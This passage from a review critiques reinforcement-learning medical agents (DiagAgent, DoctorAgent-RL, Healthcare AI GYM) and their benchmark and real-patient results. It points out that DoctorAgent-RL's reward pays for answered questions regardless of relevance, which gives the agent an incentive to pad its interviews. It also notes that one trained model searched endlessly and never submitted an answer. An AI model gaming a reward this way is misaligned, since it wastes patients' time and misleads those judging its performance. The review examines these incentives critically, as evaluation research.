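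The 14-billion-parameter model also improved on five external sets of questions about health records. Its success rate rose from 35.4% to 51.2% on one set, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on a harder one, EHR-Complex, which also draws on MIMIC-IV. Specialised training can damage other abilities. The smallest model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.9% to 33.7% after fine-tuning and GRPO, while the other four models improved on average across eight general and medical tests.

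### Ordinary medical questions

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* has two results on examination questions that appear to conflict but rest on different comparisons. It reports that the benefits of agentic RL do not carry over to text questions, and that its own method, TT-OPD, gained 16.4 points on MedQA.

| Model and test conditions | MedQA | Medical questions from MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 70.7% | 83.8% |
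| After GRPO, no tools | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| Untrained, with tools | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| After GRPO, with tools | 85.5% | 60.1% |
| After TT-OPD, with tools | 87.1% | 65.5% |

Without tools, the software checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, and GRPO made no difference to that. The model's medical knowledge did not change. With tools, the model can also search medical text. The trained model with tools scored 16.4 points higher than the untrained model without them. Access to the tools accounts for 8.1 of those points and training for the other 8.3. GRPO alone added 6.7 points.

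Training therefore taught the model to use its tools better on MedQA. MedQA is close to the training tasks, which included questions converted from it and similar collections, although Jeong checked that none of the test questions were among them. On MMLU, the tools lowered the untrained model's score by 23 points, and TT-OPD recovered only five. The trained model also came to depend on its tools. When it had to answer in a single response, it scored zero on every benchmark because it started a search and never submitted an answer.

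Training with tools also did little to improve how well the agent read hospital records. On two sets of record tasks, scored by whether the agent made the expected tool calls, TT-OPD beat the untrained model with the same tools by 0.6 and 1.2 points, and plain GRPO did slightly worse than the untrained model.

ResidencyRL's results on complete CRAFT-MD vignettes are broadly similar, with no gain on multiple-choice questions and a small gain on free-text answers. Doctor-R1 is the exception, with the large reported gains on examination questions discussed earlier.

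### Cases from outside the training hospital

DiagAgent's training cases come from MIMIC-IV, which draws on a single hospital in Boston. Qiu and colleagues describe their wider test as multi-centre, but its three outside sources are published case reports, a public collection of sample medical notes, and synthetic patients from DDXPlus, rather than the records of three other hospitals.

In these outside cases, DiagAgent's choice of the next test, based on the findings so far, matched the case record 65.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for GPT-4o. Its diagnosis from the available findings was right in 92.6% of cases, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4o. In complete encounters, DiagAgent scored 63.8% and Claude-4-Sonnet scored 60.1%.

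DiagAgent still beat its closest competitor, but by much less than on MIMIC-IV. Its lead in choosing tests shrank from 44 points to 13, and its lead in complete encounters from 11 points to under four. The comparison is rough because the closest competitor may differ between evaluations. Even so, the drop suggests that DiagAgent had partly learned one hospital's test-ordering habits. Its advantage held up better on criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases, where its weighted score was 50.3 against 39.1 for Claude-4-Sonnet.

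In the complete encounters, DiagGym still generated the test results, as it had during training. The patients came from elsewhere, but their blood test and scan results followed patterns DiagGym had learned from MIMIC-IV.

### DoctorAgent-RL and its 20 real patients

DoctorAgent-RL moved further from simulation than the other systems. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it by training Qwen2.5-7B to question patients and then give a diagnosis and recommendations. They took cases from three collections of real Chinese doctor–patient conversations, translated them into English, and used 8,086 for training and 2,082 for testing, in eight categories of disease. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B played the patient.

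The model first learned from 1,000 example dialogues, to which DeepSeek-V3 had added written reasoning. GRPO then trained it with a reward in three parts:

$$R=5\,(F_{\text{diagnosis}}+F_{\text{advice}})+R_{\text{information}}+R_{\text{compliance}}.$$

Each $F$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's words overlap with the reference answer. The agent earns 1 point for each question the patient answers and loses 2 when the patient refuses to answer. It also loses 2 points for a badly formed question and 5 for running out of turns without a diagnosis.

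Counting the words an answer shares with the reference is hard to exploit, but it gives no credit for "heart attack" when the reference is "myocardial infarction". The reward for asking questions is a bigger weakness. Ten answered questions earn as much reward as a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice, and an answer about a hobby earns as much as one about chest pain. This gives the agent an incentive to use all its turns.

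For each training episode, the software set a random budget of 2 to 10 turns and showed the agent after every step how many turns remained. Training with a fixed budget instead lowered the score under that same budget by only 1.2 points, but the agent then kept to the length it had trained on, regardless of the limit at test time. These findings are a clinical counterpart to the BudgetMix results, though with less detailed measurements.

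In simulation, the full DoctorAgent-RL system scored 53.9 out of 100 for diagnosis and advice, as judged by a larger Qwen model. The score fell by 6.5 points without reinforcement learning and by 5.5 without the example dialogues. Evaluators who did not know which model produced each dialogue ranked DoctorAgent-RL first for diagnosis, question quality and coverage in 100 simulated cases.

Feng and colleagues then recruited 20 patients, aged from their twenties to their eighties, who consulted the agent online in real time about their own health problems. These covered 15 common diseases. Professional evaluators scored the dialogues for diagnosis, advice and question quality. The agent's diagnosis exactly matched the true one for 14 of the 20 patients (70%).

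With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The main text describes no comparison group and does not explain how the researchers established the true diagnoses. It also does not report whether patients followed the advice or what happened to them. The result shows that an agent trained against a simulated patient can hold a usable conversation with a real patient and often reach the right answer. It can't show that reinforcement learning helped, because the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning was not tested on these patients.

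The researchers' conclusion that the test bridges the gap between simulation and reality is too strong. They also report negligible differences in the agent's performance between diseases included in its training and new ones. That comparison appears to use the same 20 patients, and results from two groups that small could look alike even if the agent were considerably worse on new diseases.

DoctorAgent-RL scored 22.3% on HealthBench, which its developers called the best result among the small open models they compared. However, in Lai and colleagues' evaluation, even Qwen3-8B without further training scored higher.

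### Real-patient studies of other conversational systems

Several conversational systems have been tested more extensively with people, but they were trained in other ways. In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a prospective feasibility study of AMIE in a primary care clinic. Liévin and colleagues cite the study as showing conversational safety and promising clinical reasoning with real patients. They also list SymptomAI, a prompted system that Google researchers tested with 13,917 participants through a Fitbit app. By their own account, neither system learned from rewards for whole encounters.

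Tests with patient actors are an intermediate step between simulation and the clinic. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists judged AMIE's plan after the first visit appropriate in 95% of 100 scenarios, compared with 72% for primary care physicians. That version of AMIE achieved this without agentic RL, so success in a clinic would not by itself be evidence that agentic RL helps.

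Liévin and colleagues describe only one of the agentic RL systems they survey, DoctorAgent-RL, as tested with real patients. They call for tests of their own agent with human actors and for prospective clinical studies. To isolate the effect of training, a clinical study would have to randomly assign patients to the trained agent or its starting model, with a clinician supervising both, and confirm the diagnoses at follow-up. It could also measure how many ill or frightened patients keep answering questions through the longer interviews that ResidencyRL's training produced.
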